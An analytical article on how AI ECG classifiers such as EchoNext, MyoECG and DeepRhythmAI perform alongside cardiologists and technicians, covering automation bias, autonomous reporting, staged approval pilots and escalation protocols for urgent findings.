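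*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier helped cardiologists read ECGs. The classifier, MyoECG, looks for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Six cardiologists read 403 ECGs without MyoECG, then read them again a month later with its probability and yes-or-no answer. Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 74%, but MyoECG by itself was 82.9% accurate.

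Across the 2,418 pairs of readings, the cardiologists corrected 317 of their roughly 856 wrong answers (37%) and changed 100 right answers (about 6%) to wrong ones. Three corrections for each new error is a good ratio, but the cardiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the software. In this test set, 65% of patients had the disease, and the cardiologists knew nothing about the patients except their ECGs.

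### When a doctor can't see the finding

EchoNext is the clearest case of software that people can't easily check. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients. It flags heart failure on either side of the heart, valve disease, pulmonary hypertension, and severe thickening of the heart muscle that abnormal deposits can cause (Shryock, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG*).

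In the developers' comparison with cardiologists, the cardiologists could see the software's output in half of the 3,200 reviews. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that those who saw it identified 69% of the structural heart disease. Seeing the output therefore closed only 5 of the 13 percentage points between unaided cardiologists (64%) and the software (77%). The researchers said this result "warrants further exploration" (AJMC, 2025). One plausible explanation is that the cardiologists rejected correct flags because nothing on the trace looked wrong to them. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), project leader Pierre Elias says that after reading more than 10,000 ECGs he still can't see what the model detects.

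Overriding flags based on the trace doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the finding in it. In the earlier example of 10,000 ECGs at 2% prevalence, the tool flags 180 patients with the disease and 980 without it. If a cardiologist cancels 30% of the flags with no real ability to tell which are false, that removes 294 false alarms and 54 true cases, and the remaining flags are still right only 15.5% of the time. The hospital would do better to raise the threshold, which at least cancels the flags with the lowest scores.

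A reviewer can still catch problems unrelated to recognising the disease. The electrodes may be in the wrong places, the patient may have a pacemaker, or the recording may belong to someone else. The patient may have had a normal echocardiogram last month, or may be too ill to benefit from a diagnosis.

The cardiologists in the EchoNext study had no medical history or physical examination to work from, according to an ICNS summary, so the study probably understates what a doctor adds in a clinic. But a history can also mislead. NewYork-Presbyterian describes a 45-year-old man who went to an emergency department with breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had flagged his ECG as part of a trial, and a follow-up echocardiogram found advanced cardiomyopathy. He had a heart transplant six months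 after the diagnosis. A reviewer allowed to dismiss that flag would have had good reason to, given the smoke exposure and normal X-ray.

The developers also ran EchoNext on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. It rated about 9% as high risk. Just over half of those patients then had their first echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of the scans found structural disease, about double the usual rate. ICNS calls this a silent cohort, which would mean the treating doctors did not see the scores and ordered the scans for their own reasons. The rate of disease might well be lower among the 3,400 or so high-risk patients who had no scan.

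In the interview study *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, one clinician recalled the stress of being unable to find the STEMI, a type of heart attack, on an ECG headed "STEMI". Several interviewees had learned in training to ignore the printed interpretation. That habit is defensible with a rule-based program, because a doctor can check the ST segments it measures, but it is worse with software like Queen of Hearts, which learned from angiograms and may be right about an ECG on which the doctor sees nothing.

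### Three ways to combine a reader and a classifier

The value of a review also depends on what happens when the reader and the classifier disagree. Suppose the classifier has 90% sensitivity, the reader has 80%, and their errors are independent, so the reader is as likely to spot a case the classifier missed as any other.

If the reader reads everything and the hospital acts on either positive, a patient is missed only when both fail:

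0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

If the hospital follows the classifier alone, it misses 10% of patients with the condition. If the reader sees only flagged recordings, and the hospital acts only when the reader agrees, it finds 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of these patients and misses 28%.

The table applies these rules to 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence, and assumes a specificity of 90% for both the reader and the classifier.

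| Arrangement | Recordings read | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, act on either positive | 10,000 | 4 | 1,862 |
| Follow the classifier | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Read only flagged recordings, act if both agree | 1,160 | 56 | 98 |

Adding a reader who sees only the flagged ECGs nearly triples the number of missed patients but removes 882 false alarms, about 25 for each extra miss. This is a reasonable choice when a miss is less than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* cites authors who would have doctors save time by reading only the ECGs that the machine calls abnormal, and warns that this increases the risk of a wrong interpretation. Having the reader check every ECG avoids 16 of the classifier's misses, but adds 55 false alarms for each miss avoided and takes more reading time. Following the classifier without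 any reader needs stronger evidence than this arithmetic.

In practice, software and people often struggle with the same recordings, so their errors are not independent. A reader who sees that the software found nothing may also look less carefully. If the reader catches only half of the classifier's misses instead of 80%, they will miss 5% of patients instead of 2% when reading every recording. A reader who always agreed with the software would miss 10% under any of the three arrangements, including the one in which they read all 10,000 recordings.

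In the Los Angeles over-reads that Chiu and colleagues studied, physicians deleted ischaemia-related terms from the automated draft 39.4% of the time, but added a given term that the draft lacked 0.13% of the time. This is the pattern one would expect from errors of omission. However, the program may overcall ischaemia and rarely miss it, in which case the physicians were right. The study had no independent diagnosis, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

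### What the reader sees, and when

The easiest way to get an independent reading is to have the reader record an answer before the software displays its own. The reader should also record the intended treatment, since the 2009 trial found that wrong advice can change the treatment without changing the reading. None of the ECG experiments above compared reading before the output with reading after it. Kashou's and Ding's participants read alone first, but in a separate session.

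If the computer report does save 52 seconds per ECG, a doctor who reads 100 a day would spend about 87 more minutes a day by interpreting each one before seeing the report. To measure how well its doctors read without help, a hospital could ask for unaided readings on a random tenth of recordings, which would take each doctor about nine more minutes a day. At 2% prevalence, though, each doctor's sample would include a patient with the disease only about once every five days.

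The evidence for highlighting the part of an image or trace that drove the score is stronger in radiology than in cardiology. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a German study in which annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the readings of internal medicine and emergency physicians, and improved radiologists' readings only slightly. An X-ray annotation can point to a shadow for the doctor to judge, but ECG highlights tend to be less specific. When Ding and colleagues mapped the parts of the trace that influenced MyoECG, the highlights fell mainly around the QRS complex and the T wave, which are present in every normal heartbeat, so a reader could see where to look but not what was wrong. The cardiologists in the study did not see the maps, so the maps' effect on accuracy is unknown. *Advances in the Interpretation of the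 Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* calls explainable features essential for sustained clinical trust, but trust also makes people more likely to accept wrong advice.

One experiment has directly tested showing clinicians a computer's uncertainty about an ECG, and its results give the practice little support. *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues) gave 91 clinicians an online survey of 36 ECGs, 12 of which showed a STEMI. Most of the ECGs carried a "certainty index", an invented percentage for how sure the computer was of a STEMI. A high index (80% to 100%) halved the odds of a correct reading compared with no index. A low index (0% to 20%) raised the odds slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

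The paper concludes that displaying an index improved accuracy overall, with an odds ratio of 1.06, but its counts show lower accuracy with an index. Clinicians got 1,868 of 2,535 readings right with an index (73.7%) and, by subtraction, 574 of 727 without one (79.0%). The safest conclusion is that a confident number influences people whether or not the confidence is warranted. A calibrated percentage might do better, but this study did not test one. Jabbour and colleagues found that withholding the answer instead can lead to undertreatment.

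Listing several possible diagnoses is another way to express doubt. In Novotny's experiment, both groups were more accurate with four suggestions than with one that might be wrong. Novotny and colleagues think a list makes readers weigh alternatives instead of anchoring on the first idea they see. But the list always contained the right answer, and every participant saw the lists last, after reading the same ECGs twice. A real system could build its list by conformal prediction, which at least controls how often the right answer is missing.

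### Overrides, workload and training

Many systems could ask doctors to give a reason for overriding a flag. There is little evidence on whether this improves decisions, and it could make them worse. If rejecting a flag takes four clicks and accepting it takes one, busy doctors will accept more flags, including false ones. Asking for a brief reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects the flag would remove that difference. For a tool like EchoNext, the list of permitted reasons should leave out "not visible on the ECG" and include things the doctor can know, such as a recent normal echocardiogram.

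Reasons for overrides would also help a hospital interpret its override rate, which is hard to interpret alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them and others almost none. The fall could mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the software, or that they stopped checking. To find out which, a hospital would need follow-up diagnoses for a sample of accepted and rejected flags. The share of ECG drafts that physicians changed at the Los Angeles hospital also fell, from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, which is likely, though growing complacency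 would also lower the figure.

When MyoECG ran on large general collections of ECGs, its PPV was 11.0% in one American database, 4.6% in another, and 1.6% among volunteers in the UK Biobank research study, where only 0.2% had cardiomyopathy. A reviewer who received 20 flags a day would see about two true cases a day at the highest PPV and one every three days at the lowest. At the lowest, the reviewer would soon learn that nearly every flag is a false alarm and would be inclined to dismiss the true cases too. Adjusting the threshold raised the three PPVs only to between 2.7% and 15.1%. The problem could grow quickly because, as Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) observe in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, doctors order ECGs readily, so the software may affect many patients.

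Searching the unflagged recordings is even duller. In the 10,000-patient example, someone who reads 100 of them a day would find a case the software missed only every four or five days. Hospitals could mix in old recordings of known misses, perhaps one in every 50, and count how many the reader finds. This would measure the reader's attention directly and give them a reason to keep looking.

A daily limit on readings is a sensible precaution, but the ECG evidence does not show what the limit should be. At the Los Angeles hospital, a handful of physicians read most of the ECGs. The eight busiest deleted 76.0% of the pacemaker-related terms in their drafts, compared with 51.3% for the other physicians, so reading many ECGs did not obviously make them accept drafts passively. However, they may also have been better at recognising pacemaker errors, and the study did not record how many ECGs each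 physician read in a day. A hospital could set its own limit by checking whether readers catch a smaller share of planted errors late in a session.

Training works best when it focuses on specific errors. *Sharing and Teaching Electrocardiograms to Minimize Infarction (STEMI)* (2021) reports a programme that sent emergency physicians weekly feedback on ECGs, including subtle signs of blocked arteries that the usual criteria miss. The time from ECG to activation of the catheterisation team fell by 20 minutes, with no increase in activations for patients who turned out to have no blocked artery. The programme did not involve AI, but the same format could show doctors, every week, recordings from their own hospital that the classifier got wrong.

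General instruction about AI looks less protective. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice to one group contained deliberate, serious errors. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

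### The pull of liability

Decision support leaves the diagnosis with the clinician, who will probably have to explain the decision if a patient is harmed. How a court would judge that decision depends on the country's law and on what counts as ordinary good practice there. Good practice is still unsettled for new software, but clinicians will act on their fears of how a court would judge them.

If a doctor accepts a false flag and orders a scan, the scan is normal and hardly anyone complains, but overriding a true flag leaves a dated record that the software was right and the doctor dismissed it. Suppose a doctor treats wrongly overriding a flag as 500 times worse than wrongly accepting one. By the threshold formula, they will accept any flag with at least a 1 in 501 chance of being right, or 0.2%. Even the least likely flags in the invented calibration test had a 5% chance, so the doctor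 would accept them all. The hospital would be paying for a review that never cancels anything, and patients would wait longer for echocardiograms.

Liability pushes doctors the other way when the software flags nothing. A doctor who is uneasy about an ECG may feel that a negative result on file justifies going no further. If the classifier missed the disease, liability has encouraged an error of omission.

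Responsibility is even less clear when clinicians use a classifier outside the hospital's own systems. They can now submit an ECG to EchoNext for free through OpenEvidence, a medical reference platform. A doctor covering a night shift could receive a positive result for another doctor's patient and have no agreed way to pass it on.

A written policy can reduce some of this pressure. It would name the person responsible for each flag, list the grounds on which that person may close it, and commit the hospital to judging an override by what the doctor knew at the time. Recording a reason then protects the doctor as well as the patient. The policy would also have to specify what a doctor should do when the software finds nothing but the patient still looks ill. For suspected heart attacks, the doctor should carry on as if the software had not been used.

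## Deciding what the classifier may report without human review

A reviewer who accepts every flag, or dismisses correct ones, takes time without making patients safer. Hospitals and heart-monitoring companies therefore have reason to ask which results need a reviewer. In autonomous reporting, a result takes effect, or the software sets a recording aside, without a person checking it. The best evidence on this practice comes from long recordings, where software could replace the technicians who read them before a doctor does.

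### The case for autonomy

In a commentary on their study of DeepRhythmAI, Johnson and colleagues describe checking more than a million heartbeats per recording as highly repetitive and prone to error. Trained technicians are also in short supply, so patients wait for results, and some may not get treatment in time. Software could send a report almost as soon as the recording arrives. It could also make longer monitoring of more patients affordable, though the AMALFI trial gives reason to doubt that this would prevent many strokes.

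Companies that sell ECG software make a similar argument about volume. Shryock (2026), in *AccurKardia wins FDA clearance for next-generation ECG analysis system*, reports that AccurECG 2.0 identifies 13 rhythms and returns results in minutes. AccurKardia's chief executive says customers could expand their monitoring programmes without a proportional increase in clinical work. The company's term for the product, "fully automated", describes the analysis, and whether a clinician then confirms the report is a separate decision.

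Supporters also point out that human reports contain mistakes. Johnson and colleagues say that a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic tool needs to know "How likely is it that this report is wrong?" A doctor could ask the same about a report from a technician, who, unlike software, gets tired. Earlier studies had found AI models about as accurate as cardiologists at classifying rhythms, and cardiologists generally read ECGs better than technicians do. Johnson and colleagues think hospitals still did not let such models report directly because nobody had measured the effect on a whole population of patients.

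### The case against

A doctor can reject a false alarm, but nobody reviews a recording that the software sets aside. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes among these recordings "may never be discovered".

A gap in human review can last for years, even in a service designed to include it. Philips heart-monitoring software was meant to pass ECG events to technicians for review. According to the FDA's recall record, someone had disabled one analysis step, and between July 2022 and July 2024 some events never reached a technician. The software had not misread the ECGs. An FDA notice mentions 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault, although such reports do not prove that the fault caused them.

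The same fault shows how one error can repeat across many sites. MedTech Dive reports that the recall affected nearly 41,300 customers. A technician who can't recognise an unusual rhythm misses it only in their own recordings, and a colleague may catch it the next time the patient wears a monitor. Even if a classifier's average error rate is lower than the technicians', one that can't recognise the rhythm will probably miss it in every hospital that uses it, and again when the patient returns.

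It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has had an agreement with Utah that allows its software to renew routine prescriptions. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not settled whether the company bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally would. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, objects that "No software application holds a medical license" and that companies seek to avoid the liability that clinicians face. It supported the Utah Medical Licensing Board's (2026) call to suspend the programme pending further review. The board had also complained about how late it learned of the agreement.

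A contract can settle part of this question. In a second Utah pilot, software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output. A hospital could demand the same commitment from an ECG company, which would help patients who found out about a missed diagnosis, though many would not find out.

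### The DRAI MARTINI study

DRAI MARTINI, Johnson and colleagues' study of DeepRhythmAI, is the largest test of analyzing long ECG recordings without a human reader. It used recordings from 14,606 US patients whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019 for reasons such as palpitations or fainting. At the time, 167 certified technicians had reviewed the recordings in full with help from an older type of software and chosen episodes to report to the doctors. The researchers later ran DeepRhythmAI on the same raw signals.

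To check whether the software or the technicians were right, the researchers searched randomly chosen recordings for rhythms that one or both had marked. They took at most one 34-second strip per patient for each rhythm and method, up to 500 strips for each critical rhythm and 250 for each less serious one. Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled every beat in the resulting 5,235 strips without knowing how the researchers had selected them. Labelling took each expert more than 30 hours.

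The study counted five rhythms as critical: AF and other supraventricular tachycardias (fast rhythms that start above the lower chambers) lasting at least 30 seconds, ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds, a pause of at least 3.5 seconds, and third-degree block, in which signals from the upper chambers don't reach the lower ones.

| Rhythm | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, technicians | PPV, software | PPV, technicians |
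|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Long pause | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Third-degree block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| All five | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The software missed 3.2 critical rhythms per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3. Technicians were 7.8 times as likely as the software to miss a critical rhythm in recordings of one or two days and 17.9 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more, which supports the claim that software performs more steadily.

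The software missed fewer cases than the technicians but raised more false alarms. The F1 score, which weights sensitivity and PPV equally, was nearly the same for both (82.7% for the software and 81.5% for the technicians), so the case for the software depends on a miss being worse than a false alarm. For ventricular tachycardia, the published rates imply that the software would find about 2.3 more cases per 1,000 patients and raise about 16 more false alarms, or seven for each extra case. That is worthwhile for a rhythm that can kill, provided that doctors keep checking carefully when nearly three of every four flags are wrong.

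Johnson and colleagues propose removing the technician's check and keeping only the physician's. The published rates imply about 320 critical findings, true and false, per 1,000 patients. The physician would therefore have no critical finding to check in at least 680 of the 1,000 recordings. In usual care, a technician looks through those recordings.

### How far the result holds

The paper gives several false-alarm rates, and they have different denominators.

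| Denominator | Software | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Days of monitoring | 12 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 |
| Recordings | 1 per 6 | 1 per 14 |
| Critical findings reported | 28.7% | 17.3% |

The paper calls the figures in the first row a false-positive event rate over the full recordings, but they appear to be a count per patient. The third row follows from the second, because 12 false alarms per 1,000 days, over an average recording of 14.4 days, is about one for every six recordings. The 6.3% in the first row is only about one in 16, most likely because the daily rate includes repeated false alarms in the same recording and the 6.3% does not. The first three rows leave out flags that named the wrong critical rhythm, since a doctor would have needed to see those recordings anyway, but the last row counts them as false.

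On the per-patient count, the software adds 40 false alarms per 1,000 patients and avoids 37 misses, or about one false alarm for each miss avoided. On the daily count, it adds about 100 false alarms, or 2.7 for each miss avoided. Both ratios are small compared with the 105 to one in the earlier screening example. These totals cover only critical rhythms. For runs of ventricular tachycardia shorter than ten seconds, the software wrongly reported them in 24% of patients who had none, compared with 4% for the technicians. Including these runs in a service's reports would give doctors many more false alarms to review.

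The sampling method overstates both sensitivities because it leaves out rhythms that the software and the technicians both missed. Per 1,000 patients, the software alone missed 3.2 rhythms, the technicians alone missed 44.3, and both found about 178. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 0.8 (3.2 × 44.3 / 178). The true number is probably higher, because a noisy signal can cause both to miss the same rhythm. If both missed 10 per 1,000, the software's total misses would rise to 13.2 and the technicians' to 54.3. The software would still miss far fewer, but the ratio of technician to software misses would fall from about 14 to 4.

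The paper's claim that the software would miss 17 times fewer diagnoses comes from a more lenient count, in which a critical rhythm isn't a miss if the software or technician found it but gave it the wrong name. By that count, the software had 2.3 misses per 1,000 patients and the technicians had 39.4.

Johnson and colleagues judge the software safe partly because it beats a benchmark from heart-attack testing. Guidelines accept a single blood test to rule out serious heart problems if its NPV is at least 99% and its PPV at least 70%. This standard is weak here because the technicians' reports, with an NPV of 99.1%, would also pass despite the rhythms they missed. The software's PPV also falls below 70% for long pauses, third-degree block and ventricular tachycardia.

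The maker, Medicalgorithmics, had a large part in the study. Several authors were its employees, and two current employees and a former one wrote the program that selected the strips. An employee ran the analysis with the lead author, who received consulting fees from the company. However, the lead author designed the study before receiving the fees, no employee sat on the steering committee, and the expert panels judged the strips without seeing either set of labels. The experts could still see where the software had located each heartbeat, though they could correct the positions. No independent group has yet repeated the study. The recordings all came from the company's two-lead device, so the results may not apply to a single-lead patch.

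The technicians' performance in DRAI MARTINI is also a poor guide to what human review could achieve today. They knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which should have helped them. But they used older software, whereas technicians in AMALFI reviewed the findings of a deep-learning network. DRAI MARTINI compared its technicians with a new network working alone, and did not test technicians using that network. Technicians who read only the network's flags could remove many false alarms before they reached a doctor, but might also remove some true ones.

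The study did not follow any patients whose doctors relied on the software. It treats extra false alarms as acceptable because a cardiologist can correct them, but in the 2004 study of false atrial fibrillation labels, the ordering doctor failed to correct the mistake for 92 of 382 patients.

### Letting the software do part of the job

A hospital or company can let the classifier report some results on its own and have people review the rest. That choice determines which errors go unchecked.

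| What the software does alone | Errors nobody checks | Errors someone can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clears recordings it finds normal | Missed disease, including kinds it does not look for | False alarms, when a clinician reads the flagged recordings |
| Reports one rhythm, such as AF | False diagnoses and misses of that rhythm | Errors about other rhythms, if a clinician reads for them |
| Notifies a consumer | Misses, and false alarms that the user never follows up | False alarms that the user takes to a doctor |

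Clearing normal recordings saves the most work, because most recordings are normal. In the example of 10,000 ECGs at 2% prevalence, the tool leaves 8,840 unflagged and misses 20 patients. Suppose a doctor reviewing the unflagged ECGs would catch half of those 20 and spend two minutes on each recording. Clearing the recordings automatically would then save 295 hours and lose ten diagnoses, or one for every 29 hours saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease and on what else the doctor would do with the time.

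That calculation assumes that the disease the tool looks for is the only thing to find, but a recording without a blocked artery or AF may still show another abnormality. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found 28 ECGs on which the device's program had overlooked a conduction disturbance, a fault in how the electrical signal spreads through the heart. A doctor who read only the ECGs the program called abnormal would see such a fault only if the program had flagged the ECG for another reason. A hospital should therefore let software clear recordings only if it covers everything the human reader was expected to find.

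Reporting a single rhythm avoids having to decide what counts as normal, and AF is the best candidate. The DRAI MARTINI rates imply that about 127 of every 1,000 patients had AF. DeepRhythmAI would miss one of them and wrongly diagnose 27 others, while the technicians would miss 12 and wrongly diagnose 14. A doctor could check every positive result from the software by looking at strips from only about 153 patients. Dropping that check would save little time and could put some of the 27 on an anticoagulant they don't need. The software's negative results are better suited to release without review, because checking them means reading the other 847 recordings.

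The AMALFI trial relied on technicians with no later over-read. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* reports that the trial also required no further test to confirm AF, though patients' own doctors could order one. A service that removed both the technician and the doctor's confirmation would leave the software's AF diagnoses unchecked.

With consumer devices, any check depends on the user following up. In the Apple Heart Study, only about a fifth of the people who received an irregular-pulse notification returned a usable ECG patch. People who receive no notification may take that as reassurance, and nobody reviews their recordings.

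A review of studies in children, *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics*, shows how much human review can add. In one study, the Apple Watch's software correctly classified only about half of the normal rhythms and called up to 38% inconclusive. In another, doctors found further abnormalities in 9.8% of cases where the software had named the rhythm correctly, including signs of an extra electrical pathway in the heart that the software did not report. Performance in children may be a poor guide to performance in adults, but a correct rhythm label can still leave out findings a doctor would want to know about.

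### Chatbots that read ECGs

General-purpose chatbots can also interpret a picture of an ECG, and a patient or a hurried doctor could use one without involving anyone else. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) compared two of them with Queen of Hearts and ten emergency physicians on 36 ECGs. Angiograms had confirmed a blocked artery in 24 of the patients. Powerful Medical, which makes Queen of Hearts, gives the figures in its summary of the study.

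| Reader | Blocked arteries found, of 24 | False alarms, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |

The five specialist physicians found two-thirds of the blocked arteries on average, with the same false-alarm rate as ChatGPT. Each chatbot received each ECG five times in separate sessions, and its answers often differed. Agreement between sessions was 0.24 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemini's median confidence was 95% even when it was wrong, so a hospital could not use that confidence to decide which ECGs to refer to a person.

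Thirty-six ECGs are too few for precise estimates. With only 12 patients in the group without a blocked artery, the specificity of Queen of Hearts (66.7%) could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The difference in AUC between Queen of Hearts and ChatGPT was not statistically significant. All the patients had already gone for an emergency angiogram. Newer versions of both chatbots have since come out. A second small study, Powerful Medical's *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Expertise* (2025), had a similar result. Among 97 patients revived after cardiac arrest, Queen of Hearts was better than human experts or two chatbot-based tools at distinguishing patients with blocked arteries from those without, with an AUC of 0.85.

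### Releasing autonomy in stages

A hospital does not have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. Utah's acne pilot offers a model from outside cardiology. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes its three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
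| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move up a stage, Nolla has to reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot is similar but uses larger groups. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

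An ECG service could copy the stages but would need different tests for moving between them. Overall agreement means little when a disease is rare, because at 2% prevalence, software that never flagged anyone would pass Utah's 95% test. Finding no serious events among 500 patients is also weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about six per 1,000, which is about twice DeepRhythmAI's rate of missed critical rhythms.

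A better test would count how many true cases the software found. If it finds all of 60, its sensitivity is very likely to be at least 95%. At the rates in DRAI MARTINI, a service would need about 470 recordings to see 60 patients with AF, but about 8,800 to see 60 with ventricular tachycardia. It would therefore make sense to approve unreviewed reporting separately for each rhythm. The software might then report the absence of AF by itself while people still searched every recording for ventricular tachycardia. The human readers in the test would have to read the recordings without seeing the software's answer, since automation bias would otherwise inflate their agreement with it. They would also have to be better than the technicians in DRAI MARTINI, who missed a third of the ventricular tachycardia.

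The last stage is harder to transfer to ECGs. A patient who reacts badly to an acne cream usually notices and can message a physician through the app, which gives the company some warning of mistakes outside its 10% sample. A patient whose arrhythmia the software missed gets a normal report and has no reason to complain. An ECG service would have to look for such patients, for instance by sampling unflagged recordings. It should also decide before the first stage how many misses would bring back full review.

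## Escalating urgent findings

A classifier's finding helps a patient only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and for a heart attack that has to happen within minutes. Lindow and colleagues ran Queen of Hearts on the Swedish chest-pain ECGs, but the treating doctors had not seen its results. The software flagged 243 patients with a blocked artery, only 21 of whom had an angiogram within 90 minutes of the ECG. A flag might have sped up treatment for many of the others if it had reached a doctor authorised to call in the catheterisation team.

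An escalation protocol is the written plan for getting a finding to the responsible doctor. It specifies how urgent each kind of finding is, who receives it, through what channel and within what time, what to do if nobody answers, who may call off the response, and what staff must record.

### Writing the protocol

Urgency depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do, and only partly on the classifier's score. A patient with no symptoms and a 90% chance of weak pumping can usually wait a week or two for an echocardiogram, but a patient with chest pain and a 20% chance of a blocked artery should not wait an hour. Three tiers cover most findings: immediate, for a patient who could die or lose heart muscle within hours; same-day, for something like newly found AF in a patient at high risk of stroke; and routine, for a screening flag in someone who feels well. Symptoms can move a patient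 up a tier. The man treated for asthma after breathing wildfire smoke was already short of breath when EchoNext flagged his ECG, so a routine message would have been too slow.

An urgent finding should go to one named role with the power to start treatment, because members of a group may each assume that someone else is dealing with it. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) describes a Houston hospital where emergency physicians can call in the catheterisation team without asking a cardiologist. This removes one phone call but also leads to some unnecessary activations.

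Urgent findings have to go through a channel that confirms receipt. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions* describes a Swiss hospital's email system for sending doubtful ECGs to the on-call interventional cardiologist, the specialist who opens blocked arteries. Email is a good way to send the trace, but the sender can't tell whether anyone has opened it. For the immediate tier, a phone call or an alarm that the recipient must acknowledge is safer.

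Digital Watch's *Emergency cardiology gets a lift from AI-read ECGs, with fewer false activations* gives the guideline target for heart attacks as restoring blood flow within 90 minutes of first medical contact. Recording and reading the first ECG can take ten of those minutes, and the team then has to assemble, move the patient and reach the artery, which leaves perhaps ten minutes for the decision.

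Short waits can also cancel out the time the software saves. In ARISE, a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients, AI alerts for STEMI cut the median door-to-balloon time (from arrival to opening the artery) from 96 minutes to 82 among emergency patients, according to the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. Three successive alarms, each left unanswered for five minutes, would use up the 14 minutes saved.

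The alert should go to the backup automatically when the response time runs out, so that nobody has to notice that it went unanswered. If each person on the list misses one call in ten, and they miss calls for unrelated reasons, a list of two fails for one alert in 100 and a list of three for one in 1,000. But a network failure or a busy night in the emergency department can make everyone on the list miss the call, so the last step should use a different channel, such as the hospital switchboard.

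Cancelling a response needs more care than starting one. Cardiologists at the Houston hospital cancelled only five of 304 activations, and one of those five patients had a blocked artery. In the larger study of cancelled alerts described earlier, 28 of 665 patients did. Cancelling should therefore lead to a next step, such as another ECG and a blood test, rather than close the case.

Staff should record the times of the ECG, the alert, the acknowledgement and the decision, along with the reason for any stand-down and the final diagnosis. They should also agree beforehand on what counts as a false activation. *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform on False Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory* reports a rate of about 10% at a hospital that did not count an activation as false if the ECG justified an emergency angiogram, even if no artery was blocked. Cooper and colleagues counted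 such cases as false and got 38.8%. They judged 76 of their 118 false activations avoidable, which is 25% of all activations and still above 10%, so the definition explains only part of the gap between the hospitals.

The next table gives the details of the protocol for three findings. The times are starting points for a hospital to adjust, except for the 90-minute target on which the first column is based.

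| Step | Suspected heart attack | Dangerous rhythm on a home monitor | Screening flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Flag for a blocked artery in a patient with chest pain | Ventricular tachycardia lasting 30 seconds or more | Possible weak pumping in a patient without symptoms |
| Urgency | Immediate | Immediate | Routine |
| Recipient | Emergency physician treating the patient | The patient, and the on-call doctor for the clinic that prescribed the monitor | Doctor who ordered the ECG |
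| Channel | Alarm on a work phone, with the ECG attached | Phone call from the monitoring centre | Message in the patient's record, plus an email |
| Time allowed | 5 minutes to acknowledge, 10 to decide | 10 minutes to reach both | 14 days to order an echocardiogram or give a reason |
| Backup | Second emergency physician, then the on-call interventional cardiologist | Emergency contact, then an ambulance to the patient's address | Reminder at 14 days, call from a named nurse at 28 |
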